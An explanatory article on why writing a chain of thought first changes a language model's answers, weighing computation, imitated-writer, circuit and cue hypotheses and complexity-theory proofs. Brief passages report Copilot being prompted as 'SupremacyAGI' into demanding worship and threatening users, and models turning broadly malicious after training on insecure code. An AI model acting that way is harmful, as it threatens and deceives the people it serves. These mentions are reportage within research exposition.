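# Why writing an explanation first changes a language model's answer: computation, imitated writers and internal circuits

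## What happens when a language model explains before it answers

A language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts how a text will continue. Explanation-first prompting means asking the model to write out reasons or steps before it answers. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. In direct answering, the model gives its answer without writing any steps first. On many problems, most clearly in arithmetic, a model is right more often when it writes a chain of thought than when it answers directly.

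Researchers disagree about why writing an explanation first changes a model's answer. The written steps may let the model compute more before it answers, lead it to imitate a more careful writer, or activate internal components that it doesn't use when it answers directly. Telling these possibilities apart takes some knowledge of how a model produces a single word.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

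Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a number or a punctuation mark. Software splits the input into tokens and turns each into a long list of numbers, and the model passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes the two parts of a transformer's layer. Attention heads find which other words in the text matter for the current word and pass them on to a feedforward network, which does most of the calculation. The model predicts the next token only after the last layer, by giving a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according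 to the probabilities.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the next pass on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. The model's parameters, or weights, stay the same throughout. These numbers set the strength of the connections inside the network, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. Training fixed them earlier by having the model predict each next word in a huge body of text and adjusting the weights slightly after each prediction.

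Information in the model moves up from each layer to the next, and attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones. Neither route leads back down, so a result computed in a high layer can return to a low layer for further processing only through the text. Once the model has written "24", the next pass takes in "24" at the first layer like any other token. The text carries much less information than the layers hold, since a token is one choice from a vocabulary while each layer holds thousands of numbers per token. But writing the result down lets later passes use it from the first layer onward.

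Some of the newest models may not fit this picture. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report, based on reporting by The Information, that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth". A model with this design runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token, which would give it a second way to do more computation, without writing more text. The report is third-hand, and the research on explanation-first prompting overwhelmingly concerns models with a fixed stack of layers.

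### One problem, answered both ways

A simple example is the word problem "Four trays hold six eggs each. Five eggs break, and the rest are packed with eleven more. How many are packed?" The trays hold 24 eggs, 19 are left after five break, and adding eleven gives 30.

When a model answers directly, it has only the question and perhaps the words "The answer is" to work from, and its next forward pass has to produce 30. In that single pass through its layers, the model has to multiply four by six, subtract the broken eggs and add the new ones. When it writes out the steps first, it spreads this work over several passes, each with different text to work from.

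| Text the model has in front of it | What the next pass has to yield |
|---|---|
| The question, then "The answer is" | 30 |
| The question, then "4 × 6 =" | 24 |
| The question, then "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 =" | 19 |
| The question, then "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. 19 + 11 =" | 30 |

The correct next token is the same in the top and bottom rows. In the bottom row, though, the model could get it right by adding two adjacent numbers at the end of the text, without using the question. Earlier passes did the harder work, including choosing what to write. One of them had to produce a minus sign after the second "24", because a plus sign would have made the result wrong.

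Writing steps first allows a longer chain of operations between the question and the answer. Suppose that each number, sign and full stop is one token, and that the model has 100 layers. When the model answers directly, the longest possible chain is 100 layers. With the steps above, it writes sixteen tokens before the final answer, 30, so it makes seventeen passes and the longest possible chain is 1,700 layers. In general, writing *k* tokens before the answer in a model with *L* layers allows a chain of up to (*k* + 1) × *L* layers. This is an upper limit, and the count alone does not show that the model uses any of the extra processing.

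Writing out steps also carries a risk, because an early error can spoil the later steps. If the model writes 25 for the first product, the later passes take 25 as input and will probably produce 31. The essayist Gwern gives a simple formula for this risk in *NN Inner Monologue* (2021). If a model gets each step right with probability *P*, and one error spoils everything after it, then it gets all *n* steps right with probability *P*ⁿ. Over the three steps of the egg problem, a model with *P* = 0.9 succeeds 73% of the time and one with *P* = 0.99 succeeds 97% of the time; over five steps the figures are 59% and 95%. Gwern argues that writing out the steps helps because it breaks the task into easier pieces, which raises *P*. The formula leaves out correction, and recent models often go back and fix their errors, which raises their success rate above *P*ⁿ.

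An explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first, because each pass depends only on the text already written. A model that writes "30, because four trays of six make 24" has answered directly and then added a justification.

The egg problem illustrates the layout, but current models hardly need to write an explanation first to solve it. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, an annotated list of links, summarizes a 2026 paper by Woodruff and colleagues as estimating that frontier models can solve three-minute problems half the time with no chain of thought.

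### Activations, features and circuits

If a model answers the egg problem directly and correctly, it may still compute 24 and 19 on the way, but only as activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. Each layer produces a list of several thousand activations for each token. Activations change from text to text, unlike the model's weights. A researcher with access to the model can record activations, but a single one seldom has a clear meaning.

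More often, a combination of activations carries the meaning. A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, such as being in French or containing a subtraction. To measure how strongly a feature is present, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds up the products.

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns a list **h** of, say, 4,000 activations into a much longer list **f** of perhaps 100,000 feature strengths, and then tries to rebuild **h** from **f**. In the simplest version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

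‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ · Σ|*f*ᵢ|

Here **ĥ** is the rebuilt list, so the first term measures the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As a result, only a few features are active at once. Researchers can then look up which texts activate each feature and label it with their guess at what those texts have in common.

A circuit is a set of connected components inside a model that together carry out a task. For the first step of the egg problem, the circuit might consist of attention heads that move information about "four" and "six" to the position where the model has to produce their product, and part of a feedforward network that combines them. To show that a circuit carries out a task, researchers have to interfere with its components and see whether the output changes, because components can be active at the right moment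 without contributing to the output.

### Base, assistant and reasoning models

Developers build a chatbot in stages, starting with a base model, which they train only to predict text. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a base model as a supercharged autocomplete with no default personality, which learns to mimic the author of whatever text it has to continue. In a test for the article, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B identified the journalist Timothy B. Lee as the writer of a 143-word excerpt. The model came out before Lee's piece, so it could not have memorised the text.

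Further training turns a base model into an assistant by teaching it to play one character nearly all the time, usually a friendly, mild-mannered helper. The model can still play other characters. In February 2024, according to Understanding AI, users found that a prompt addressing Microsoft's Copilot as "SupremacyAGI" made it generate demands for worship and threats against them. Researchers use the term "persona" for a kind of writer or character that a model can imitate, including its typical knowledge, care and style.

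Reasoning models get an extra round of training, usually reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards correct answers and the model learns to write a long chain of thought before answering. These models were still new in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls them "specially trained cousins" of language models. IEEE Spectrum lists OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's R1 as models whose abilities rely on chain of thought. Reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, and some other assistants have started to do so too, according to a 2025 analysis by Maini in Gwern's directory. An experimenter who wants a direct answer from a recent model may therefore have to tell it not to write any steps, and check that the response contains none.

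### How players of a text game found the effect

The technique came from players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that the Utah company Latitude launched in December 2019. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* describes how a player types what a character does or says and a language model writes what happens next. In July 2020 Latitude offered paying players a version called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest and largest model. GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic when asked for a result outright. According to Gwern, players found that it could solve such problems if they set up a dialogue with a fictional character who worked through the sum step by step.

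Some records of this survive from the time. Gwern's directory lists threads on the message board 4chan in which players talk to Holo the Wise Wolf, a character from a series of Japanese novels, and get Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, to do arithmetic. It also lists Twitter posts from 17 July 2020. Reisner told the story to a wider public in an April 2026 article in The Atlantic.

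It is harder to establish how far the characters solved problems in their own way. In *Collection of GPT-3 results*, Kaj_Sotala (2020) passed on a report that a character with fake wolf ears might use them in her example when a player asked her to explain formal logic. He warned that the anonymous source could have made this up, and wrote that he found it hard to believe.

A reader named Sammy Martin posted some algebra under the same list, from a conversation in which he asked GPT-3 for bare results. The model correctly gave 3 for *x* + 2 = 5. For 2*x* + 6 = 10 it gave 4, which is the value of 2*x*, one step before the correct answer of 2. These few equations from one conversation can't establish whether the model could do only one operation before answering. It also solved *x*² + *x* = 110 correctly, and Martin had it redo some of its wrong answers.

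Academic papers followed. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate computations on a "scratchpad". In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google named chain-of-thought prompting, and Kojima and colleagues showed that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could be enough to elicit it. Ling and colleagues had already worked on teaching a network to write out its solutions in 2017, using algebra problems with written rationales. The players had found that GPT-3 could do this without being trained for it.

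Early guesses at the reason differed. Gwern speculated that a model like GPT-3 has no memory for unfinished work and has to use its own output instead. He added that people seldom show their work in the texts such a model learns from, so by default it answers immediately. A commenter called FactorialCode suggested under Kaj_Sotala's list that GPT-3 writes about as coherently as an average person unless it is continuing text by smart people, in which case its writing is smart too. The players' discovery fits both ideas, because a player who asked a wise character to work through a sum changed both the steps and the supposed writer.

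The egg problem has the same difficulty. The model's weights are identical whether it answers directly or explains first. But when it explains first, the text before the answer is longer, contains the numbers 24 and 19, and looks like the work of someone careful. All three differences affect the activations. If the model then answers 30 instead of 29, we can't tell from the answer alone which of them caused the change.

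## Three explanations of the effect and what each predicts

The proposed explanations all concern one quantity, the probability that a model gives a particular answer after it has written something first. Write *q* for the question, *e* for an explanation and *a* for an answer. The model produces the explanation with probability *p*(*e* | *q*), which is the probability of *e* given *q*, and then the answer with probability *p*(*a* | *q*, *e*). It could explain the same problem in many ways, so the overall probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

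*p*(*a* | *q*) = Σₑ *p*(*e* | *q*) · *p*(*a* | *q*, *e*)

Suppose a model writes correct steps for the egg problem 80% of the time and then answers 30 in 95% of those cases. The other 20% of the time it makes a slip, but still answers 30 in 10% of those cases. The model therefore answers 30 with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. *Language Model Cascades* (2022) describes chain of thought this way: given a question, the model randomly draws a thought and then an answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that the resulting probability differs from the probability that the same model gives that answer without thinking first, and this difference is the effect to explain.

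The gap is puzzling because the model writes the explanation from the question alone, so the explanation holds no information about the problem that the question lacks. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), which trained a model to write short rationales in the middle of ordinary text, notes that in principle these give no advantage over an optimal language model. Real models could gain from them because they can do only a limited amount of processing before each token. A second possibility is that a different prompt makes the model predict better answers. This could help even an optimal language model, which is only a perfect predictor of text and will usually get a question wrong if most people do.

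### The computation hypothesis

On the computation hypothesis, explaining helps because the model gets more processing before it answers. The hypothesis has two versions.

The computation account has two versions. In the first, the extra positions are enough, so any text of the same length, even filler tokens such as dots, would help as much as the written explanation. In the second, the written explanation helps because it contains the intermediate results 24 and 19, which later passes can use, and text of the same length without them would not help.

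*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) draws the same distinction for OpenAI's GPT-4. The chain might supply useful text for later steps, or writing it might let the model carry out more internal steps. To separate these possibilities, the study prompted GPT-4 to go through the same steps as before but write an asterisk in place of each result.

The two versions also allow different kinds of processing. If sixteen dots replace the written steps of the egg problem, the longest possible chain of operations falls from 1,700 layers to 100, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer. The dots do add sixteen positions where the model can work in parallel, and attention can collect the results. This could help with a problem that splits into many independent parts, but it does little for one in which each step needs the result of the last. Pan,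 Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, that filler tokens add "necessary computational depth", but that description fits written results better, because identical fillers add parallel computation.

A single explanation can both add computational steps and store a state that persists, and *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) lists these benefits together. Stored results may also help, regardless of the number of layers, because the individual steps are more common in the training data than the whole problem. A model may have seen many texts in which 24 − 5 is followed by 19 and hardly any in which the whole egg problem is followed by 30. *Why think step by step?* proves for a simple case that going through intermediate variables gives less biased estimates when the training data only show neighbouring variables together.

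### The writer hypothesis

According to the writer hypothesis, explaining helps because the text so far makes the model predict what a more careful or competent person would write. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in a footnote to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the style of the reasoning may prompt the model "to imitate a more cautious or thoughtful agent", an idea they credit to a 2022 paper by Andreas.

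In the formula, *w* stands for a kind of writer, and the answer's probability becomes an average over the kinds of writer who could have produced the text:

*p*(*a* | *q*, *e*) = Σ_w *p*(*w* | *q*, *e*) · *p*(*a* | *q*, *e*, *w*)

The explanation affects the first factor, the probability of each kind of writer. In the pure form of the hypothesis, it doesn't affect the second, so a given kind of writer is right equally often with or without steps. The formula treats a prompt as a condition on a distribution of texts. The forum post *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes prompting the same way and stresses that a condition selects what is likely rather than what is best. In its example, a model asked for a lot of paperclips describes someone going to a shop to buy them.

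To see how large the effect could be, suppose there are 1,000 texts in which people answer questions of one kind. Careful writers wrote 200 of them, and they show their steps 80% of the time and are right 90% of the time. Careless writers wrote the other 800, and they show their steps 10% of the time and are right 40% of the time.

| | Careful writers | Careless writers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
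| Texts with steps | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Of these, right | 144 | 32 | 176 |
| Texts without steps | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Of these, right | 36 | 288 | 324 |

Before anything is known about the steps, the chance of a careful writer is 0.20 and the chance of a right answer is 50%. Once steps appear, Bayes' rule gives

*p*(careful | steps) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

and the chance of a right answer rises to 0.67 × 90% + 0.33 × 40%, or 73%. Accuracy has gone up by 23 points although the steps contain no computation. An answer without steps is also a sign of carelessness. Among those texts only 5% come from careful writers and 43% are right, so an experiment that compared the two groups would find a gap of 30 points.

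The calculation assumes that a model imitating a careful writer can be right 90% of the time without writing any steps. The writer hypothesis therefore can't by itself explain why a model solves a problem that is too long for a single forward pass. At most, it can explain why a model fails to give answers it is able to produce. It also predicts that if a prompt could make the model certain it was continuing a careful writer's text, direct answers would be right 90% of the time, more often than answers that follow written steps.

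Lanham and colleagues did not test the writer hypothesis. Their footnote refers to evidence against it in Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, but does not name a result. The evidence may be the paper's check on writing style. Wei and colleagues prompted their models with worked examples. For this check, three of them each wrote their own set, and one also wrote a terser set. Every set beat direct answering by a large margin, and they concluded that the gain does not depend on a particular linguistic style. But all three wrote carefully and gave correct solutions, so the sets differed in style but little in care.

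In another test, which bears more directly on the writer hypothesis, Wei and colleagues put the reasoning in the examples after the answer instead of before it. These prompts looked like the work of equally careful people, yet the models did about as well as they did with examples that had no reasoning. The writer hypothesis could still hold if people who give an answer before justifying it are less careful, but that claim would need its own evidence.

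The writer hypothesis is different from the claim that models only imitate reasoning, though the two are easy to confuse. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue that chain of thought constrains a model to reproduce familiar forms of reasoning, with no abstract reasoning behind them. Their claim is about whether the steps are real reasoning, and it leaves open how the steps change the answer. A model that wrote "4 × 6 = 24" purely by imitation would still have 24 available for its next pass, as the computation hypothesis requires.

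### Why a requested explanation is weaker evidence

In the invented example, steps suggest a careful writer because careless writers seldom show any. But explanation-first prompting asks for steps, and careless writers also comply when asked. Suppose that 95% of careful writers and 90% of careless ones show steps on request. Then 910 of the 1,000 texts contain steps, and careful writers wrote 190 of those. The chance that a text with steps comes from a careful writer is 0.21 instead of 0.67, and accuracy is 50.4%, so almost all of the gain disappears.

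The writer hypothesis can be defended in two ways. A request for steps may itself suggest a setting, such as an exam or a textbook, where competent writers are more common. The steps may also vary in quality, so a precise and correct step is still evidence of a careful writer even if the user asked for it.

A rule of probability limits the second defence. If a model writes its own steps by drawing tokens at random from its predictions, the steps will sometimes be good, which makes a careful writer more likely, and sometimes poor, which makes one less likely. If the model's predictions are consistent with one another, these shifts cancel out on average. The same happens in the first table, where 24% of the texts that nobody requested have steps and are right 73% of the time, the other 76% have none and are right 43% of the time, and the average is still 50%. So steps that the model draws for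 itself can't raise its average accuracy by making a careful writer more likely. A prompt can, because a person chose its words. Software that always takes the most probable token can too, as can a model with inconsistent predictions, and real models are surely somewhat inconsistent.

If the writer hypothesis is right, unrequested steps should shift the imitated writer more than requested ones. Testing this inference requires a controlled comparison that uses the same question and the same steps, with and without a request for the steps. The computation hypothesis predicts no difference, because the model has the same intermediate results in both cases. There is a parallel in training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which views an AI assistant as a character that the model simulates, discusses models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure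 code, but not when the training prompts had asked for insecure code.

The closest existing data are in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (2024). Wang and Zhou gave base models a question followed by "A:", without asking for steps. They tried each of the ten most probable first tokens, rather than only the top one, and let the model continue from there. Some continuations contained a chain of thought. For each continuation, they measured the model's confidence as the difference in probability between the top two candidates for each answer token, averaged over the answer.

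One question was about the price of 16 glasses. Google's PaLM-2 Large gave the wrong answer, $60, in several continuations without steps, with confidences between 0.03 and 0.06. In a continuation with steps, it gave the correct answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.99. Wang and Zhou then examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. For 88% of the questions, the most confident of the ten continuations contained a chain of thought. Choosing the answer from the most confident continuation gave 72% accuracy, compared with 44% for the usual method.

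Wang and Zhou found that a model's answers tend to be confident and more accurate when it writes steps without being asked. Both the writer hypothesis and the computation hypothesis predict this, the latter because the continuations with steps also contain intermediate results. Wang and Zhou did not compare these continuations with the same steps written on request, which is the comparison needed to tell the two hypotheses apart.

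### The circuit hypothesis

According to the circuit hypothesis, explaining first helps because it uses internal components that the model doesn't rely on when it answers directly. The hypothesis has to be more specific than "the activations change", which is true whenever a model's output changes. Different activations during an explanation are therefore not yet evidence for it.

The stricter claim is that different components become causally necessary. Suppose that a researcher disables a set of components *C* and measures how far accuracy drops:

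*D*(*C*) = accuracy with the model intact − accuracy with *C* disabled

The circuit hypothesis requires a set *C* for which *D*(*C*) is large when the model explains first and close to zero when it answers the same questions directly.

The researcher must use questions that the model usually gets right, both when it answers directly and when it answers after written steps. If direct answers are nearly always wrong, disabling components can't lower their accuracy much, whatever those components do. The researcher should also supply the steps ready-made. Otherwise, disabling *C* might stop the model from writing good steps, which would lower accuracy even if the computation hypothesis were true.

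Even a clear difference in which components are active needs interpreting, because a model needs components that fetch 24 from the text only when 24 is written there. Pan and colleagues argue that chain of thought puts a model into a "reasoning mode", and part of their evidence is the "iteration head", an attention head that carries interim results forward from earlier steps. But the version of the computation hypothesis with stored results also predicts such heads. Evidence specific to the circuit hypothesis would have to show that components do the calculation differently, not just that some of them read earlier results. Pan and colleagues also report evidence that models use a direct shortcut alongside the written steps, which suggests that explaining adds a second route to the answer without replacing the direct one.

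Researchers can also transplant activations. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied the activations for single tokens from a run with a chain of thought into a direct-answer run on the same question. This could lead the model to a correct answer, sometimes even when the original chain had ended in a wrong one. The circuit hypothesis needs causal tests like this, but this result alone doesn't establish it, because the copied activations may only have carried an intermediate result that the usual components then used.

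### Why all three could be true

The computation hypothesis concerns the resources a model has before it answers, the writer hypothesis concerns what it learned from its training text, and the circuit hypothesis concerns how its components do the work. Because these are different questions, all three hypotheses could hold for the egg problem. The prompt could make the model more likely to imitate a careful writer, the model could then write "24" because such writers do, and a group of attention heads that isn't used in direct answering could retrieve that number for the next step.

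An experiment can therefore support one hypothesis without counting against the others. It can tell them apart only where they predict different results, a condition that Wang (2026) also sets for his own rival hypotheses in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*. Researchers still need to measure how much of the gain each of the three hypotheses explains, and the shares may well differ between tasks and models.

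### The cue account

The cue account competes with all three. It holds that words in the explanation raise the probability of the right answer by association, whether or not they form an argument. The model therefore doesn't need to follow an argument, imitate a careful person or use special components. If the question is which country's capital lies on the river Spree, an explanation that mentions Berlin makes "Germany" more likely. The false statement that Berlin lies nowhere near the Spree might do the same.

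In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) defend the closest published version, which they call "local co-occurrence activation". They had a model write explanations, put these into the context of the same or another model, and asked that model for the answer. In one setting, on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy was 49.9% without an explanation, 84.2% with one, and 69.6% with all the words of the explanation in random order.

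Wang and Wei's controls rule out the simplest versions of this account. Removing sentences that announced the answer made little or no difference, so the models were not just copying a conclusion. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no gain, so matching the topic is not enough. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the words and short phrases in the explanation.

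Cues are harder to separate from stored results. An explanation with its words in random order still contains 24 and 19. If the experimenter shuffles blocks of three words instead of single words, "4 × 6" can stay intact. A model that uses these pieces may be calculating with them, not just following an association. The cue account is most plausible for questions of fact, where some word in the explanation may be closely tied to the answer. The two accounts are easier to tell apart in a sum with unusual numbers, because few words are closely tied to its result.

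### What each account predicts

Wei and colleagues used three controls to test ideas of this kind. They had models write dots before the answer, one for each character of the equation that solved the problem, to test whether extra computation was enough to produce the effect. They had models write only the equation before the answer to test whether that was enough. They also used examples with the reasoning after the answer to test whether the prompts merely made knowledge from training easier to reach.

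A failure with dots is hard to interpret because the model may have had no practice using them. *Deciphering the Factors* concludes that models can reason internally over contentless tokens after explicit training, but that current models without that training seem unable to. The table's prediction for filler tokens below therefore assumes a model that has learned to use them.

The result of a test with wrong steps depends on where the errors are. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) put invalid reasoning into the prompt's worked examples. The model still wrote its own steps for the new question, and these could be correct, so good performance doesn't rule out that it relied on results stored in those steps. Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's own explanation, so the model had to continue from the error to reach its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid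 Traces* (2026) trained models on swapped steps. As problems required more operations, their accuracy fell more sharply than that of models trained on correct steps, which suggests that relevant content matters more in longer calculations.

In the table, the wrong or shuffled steps appear between the question and the answer, and "gain" means the improvement over ordinary direct answering. Many predictions in the circuit column are conditional because the hypothesis doesn't specify which features of a text activate the components. Its firmest prediction is about steering, which bypasses the text.

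| Change | Computation: extra positions | Computation: stored results | Writer | Circuit | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens replace the steps | Most of the gain remains | No gain | No gain, since dots are no sign of care | Gain only if fillers activate the components | No gain |
| Wrong steps | Gain remains | Answer follows the error | Gain remains if the steps still look careful | Gain remains if the form of the steps is enough | Gain remains if the helpful words do |
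| Shuffled steps | Gain remains | Smaller gain, from results that survive | Most of the gain disappears | Gain only if scrambled text activates the components | Most of the gain remains |
| Explanation after the answer | No gain | No gain | Gain remains if the prompt suggests a careful writer | Gain only if the prompt alone activates the components | No gain |
| Careful persona, direct answer | No gain | No gain | Gain | Gain only if the persona activates the components | No gain |
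| Careless persona, same correct steps | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks only if the persona suppresses the components | Gain remains |
| Steering, direct answer | No gain | No gain | Gain from a feature for careful writing | Gain from activating the components | Gain only from features tied to the answer |

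## Proofs about what written steps allow a transformer to compute

Part of the computation hypothesis is the mathematical claim that writing out steps lets a transformer solve problems it can't solve in a single forward pass. Since 2023, computer scientists have proved several versions of this claim. They treat the transformer as an abstract machine and work out what it could compute with the best possible weights, so their results don't depend on any particular model's training.

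When a model answers directly, its number of layers limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence, regardless of the question's length. This becomes a problem when longer questions require longer chains of dependent operations.

### Tracking five cups

Five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. The task is to work out where each cup ends up from a list of the positions swapped.

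| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Positions 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| Positions 1 and 5 | A E D C B |

The order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 2 and 5 before positions 1 and 2 gives E A C D B instead of B E C D A, so a model can't find the answer just by counting how often each swap occurs.

A model that answers directly can combine the swaps in pairs instead of following them one at a time, because two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the row. It can then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and continue until only one is left. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so a list of 1,000 swaps takes ten rounds and a list of a million takes twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough list needs more rounds than a model with a fixed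 number of layers can perform.

If the model writes down the row after each swap, it needs only the last row and the next swap to produce the new row. Five cups have 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. The model can find the next swap in the list by counting the rows it has already written. The same few layers can do both jobs however long the list is.

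### The classes TC⁰, NC¹ and P

Most computer scientists believe that no method can track the cups in a fixed number of rounds. Their reason comes from complexity theory, which groups problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, *n*. One such resource is the depth of a logic circuit, a network of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. (Logic circuits are unrelated to the circuit hypothesis.) The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must be done one after another.

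| Class | What can solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | Logic circuits of fixed depth, whose gates take any number of inputs and can include majority votes | Multiplying two long numbers |
| NC¹ | Logic circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to log *n* | Tracking five cups |
| P | An ordinary computer, in a number of steps that grows like *n*², *n*³ or another fixed power of *n* | Solving a set of linear equations |

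In TC⁰ and NC¹, the number of gates must also stay below some fixed power of *n*. Every problem in TC⁰ is in NC¹, and every problem in NC¹ is in P. Researchers widely believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that nobody has even proved that P contains a problem outside TC⁰.

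A forward pass fits inside TC⁰ because each layer consists of sums, products and comparisons that a shallow logic circuit can carry out, and the number of layers is fixed. The standard proof assumes that the model's width grows no faster than a power of *n* and that each number is stored in about log *n* bits. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

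The cup problem is one of the hardest in NC¹. In 1986, David Barrington proved that a simple conversion turns any problem in NC¹ into a problem about rearranging five objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that every rearrangement is a series of swaps. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five cups through lists of every length, the cup problem would be in TC⁰, and so would every other problem in NC¹. The two classes would then be equal, but researchers expect them to be different.

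Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, prove the hardness result for five or more identical objects and note that shortcuts may exist for fewer. With two cups, for example, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a fixed-depth logic circuit can compute.

For a more restricted kind of transformer, the result doesn't need an unproved assumption. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied models that store each number with a fixed number of bits and round after every addition, which they consider closer to practice. They proved that in one forward pass such a model can only solve problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose logic circuits have no majority votes. The cup problem lies outside AC⁰, so these models can't solve it for every length in one pass,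 but Li and colleagues proved that the models can solve it if they write a number of steps proportional to the length of the list.

### How many steps a problem needs

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared a transformer that writes *t* tokens before answering with a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Their main result has two halves:

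TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*)

CoT(*t*) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing roughly *t* tokens before it answers. TIME(*t*) is the set that a Turing machine can solve in roughly *t* steps, and SPACE(*t* + log *n*) is the set it can solve with roughly *t* + log *n* cells of memory. The left half of the formula means that writing *t* tokens allows at least as much computation as *t* steps of a Turing machine. The right half means that it allows no more than a Turing machine can do with roughly *t* + log *n* cells of memory.

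To prove the left half, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's new internal state, the symbols it writes on its memory tapes and the directions it moves. The model doesn't need to write out all of the memory at each step, because attention can add up the earlier moves to find the machine's current place on a tape, then retrieve the latest token that recorded a change there.

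The consequences depend on how fast the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Only problems that need about log *n* cells of memory |
| Proportional to *n* | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cup problem |
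| A fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The constructions behind these results assume an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight evenly among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest, and a slightly modified layer that can select part of its input before rescaling it. The exact match with P also requires that a token can't attend to itself. The upper limits hold without these changes.

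A very short chain of thought adds little, and Li and colleagues give a simple argument for this in their own setting. If a model chooses between two tokens at each step, ten steps allow 1,024 chains, few enough for a wide logic circuit to try them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. In general, log₂ *n* steps allow only *n* chains, so the circuit becomes wider but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise found no specific reasoning problem in which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

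Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer writing *T* tokens can reproduce any logic circuit with *T* gates. At each step, the transformer looks up the values of two earlier gates, computes the next gate and writes the result, so the circuit can have any depth while the transformer keeps a fixed number of layers. Their theorem allows different weights for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same weights for every length.

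Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for calculations that look more like schoolwork. They used arithmetic modulo a prime number, which keeps every number small enough to be a single token. Modulo 7, for instance, a model could write

(2 + 3) × 4 = 5 × 4 = 6

Each written step carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. A transformer with five layers and a fixed width can do this for expressions of any chosen maximum length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the answer directly for every length, even if its width grows polynomially with the length. Feng and colleagues proved the same contrast for systems of linear equations, where four layers are enough with written steps.

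They extended the positive result to dynamic programming, a method that splits a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order, reusing the earlier answers. For example, it can find the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements of letters that turn one word into another. Their theorem requires that the number of smaller problems grow no faster than a power of the input length, that each depend on a fixed number of input tokens and earlier answers, and that a small network can approximate each calculation efficiently. The model in this proof passes its results back as lists of numbers instead of ordinary tokens, so this result is further from a chatbot's chain of thought than the arithmetic one.

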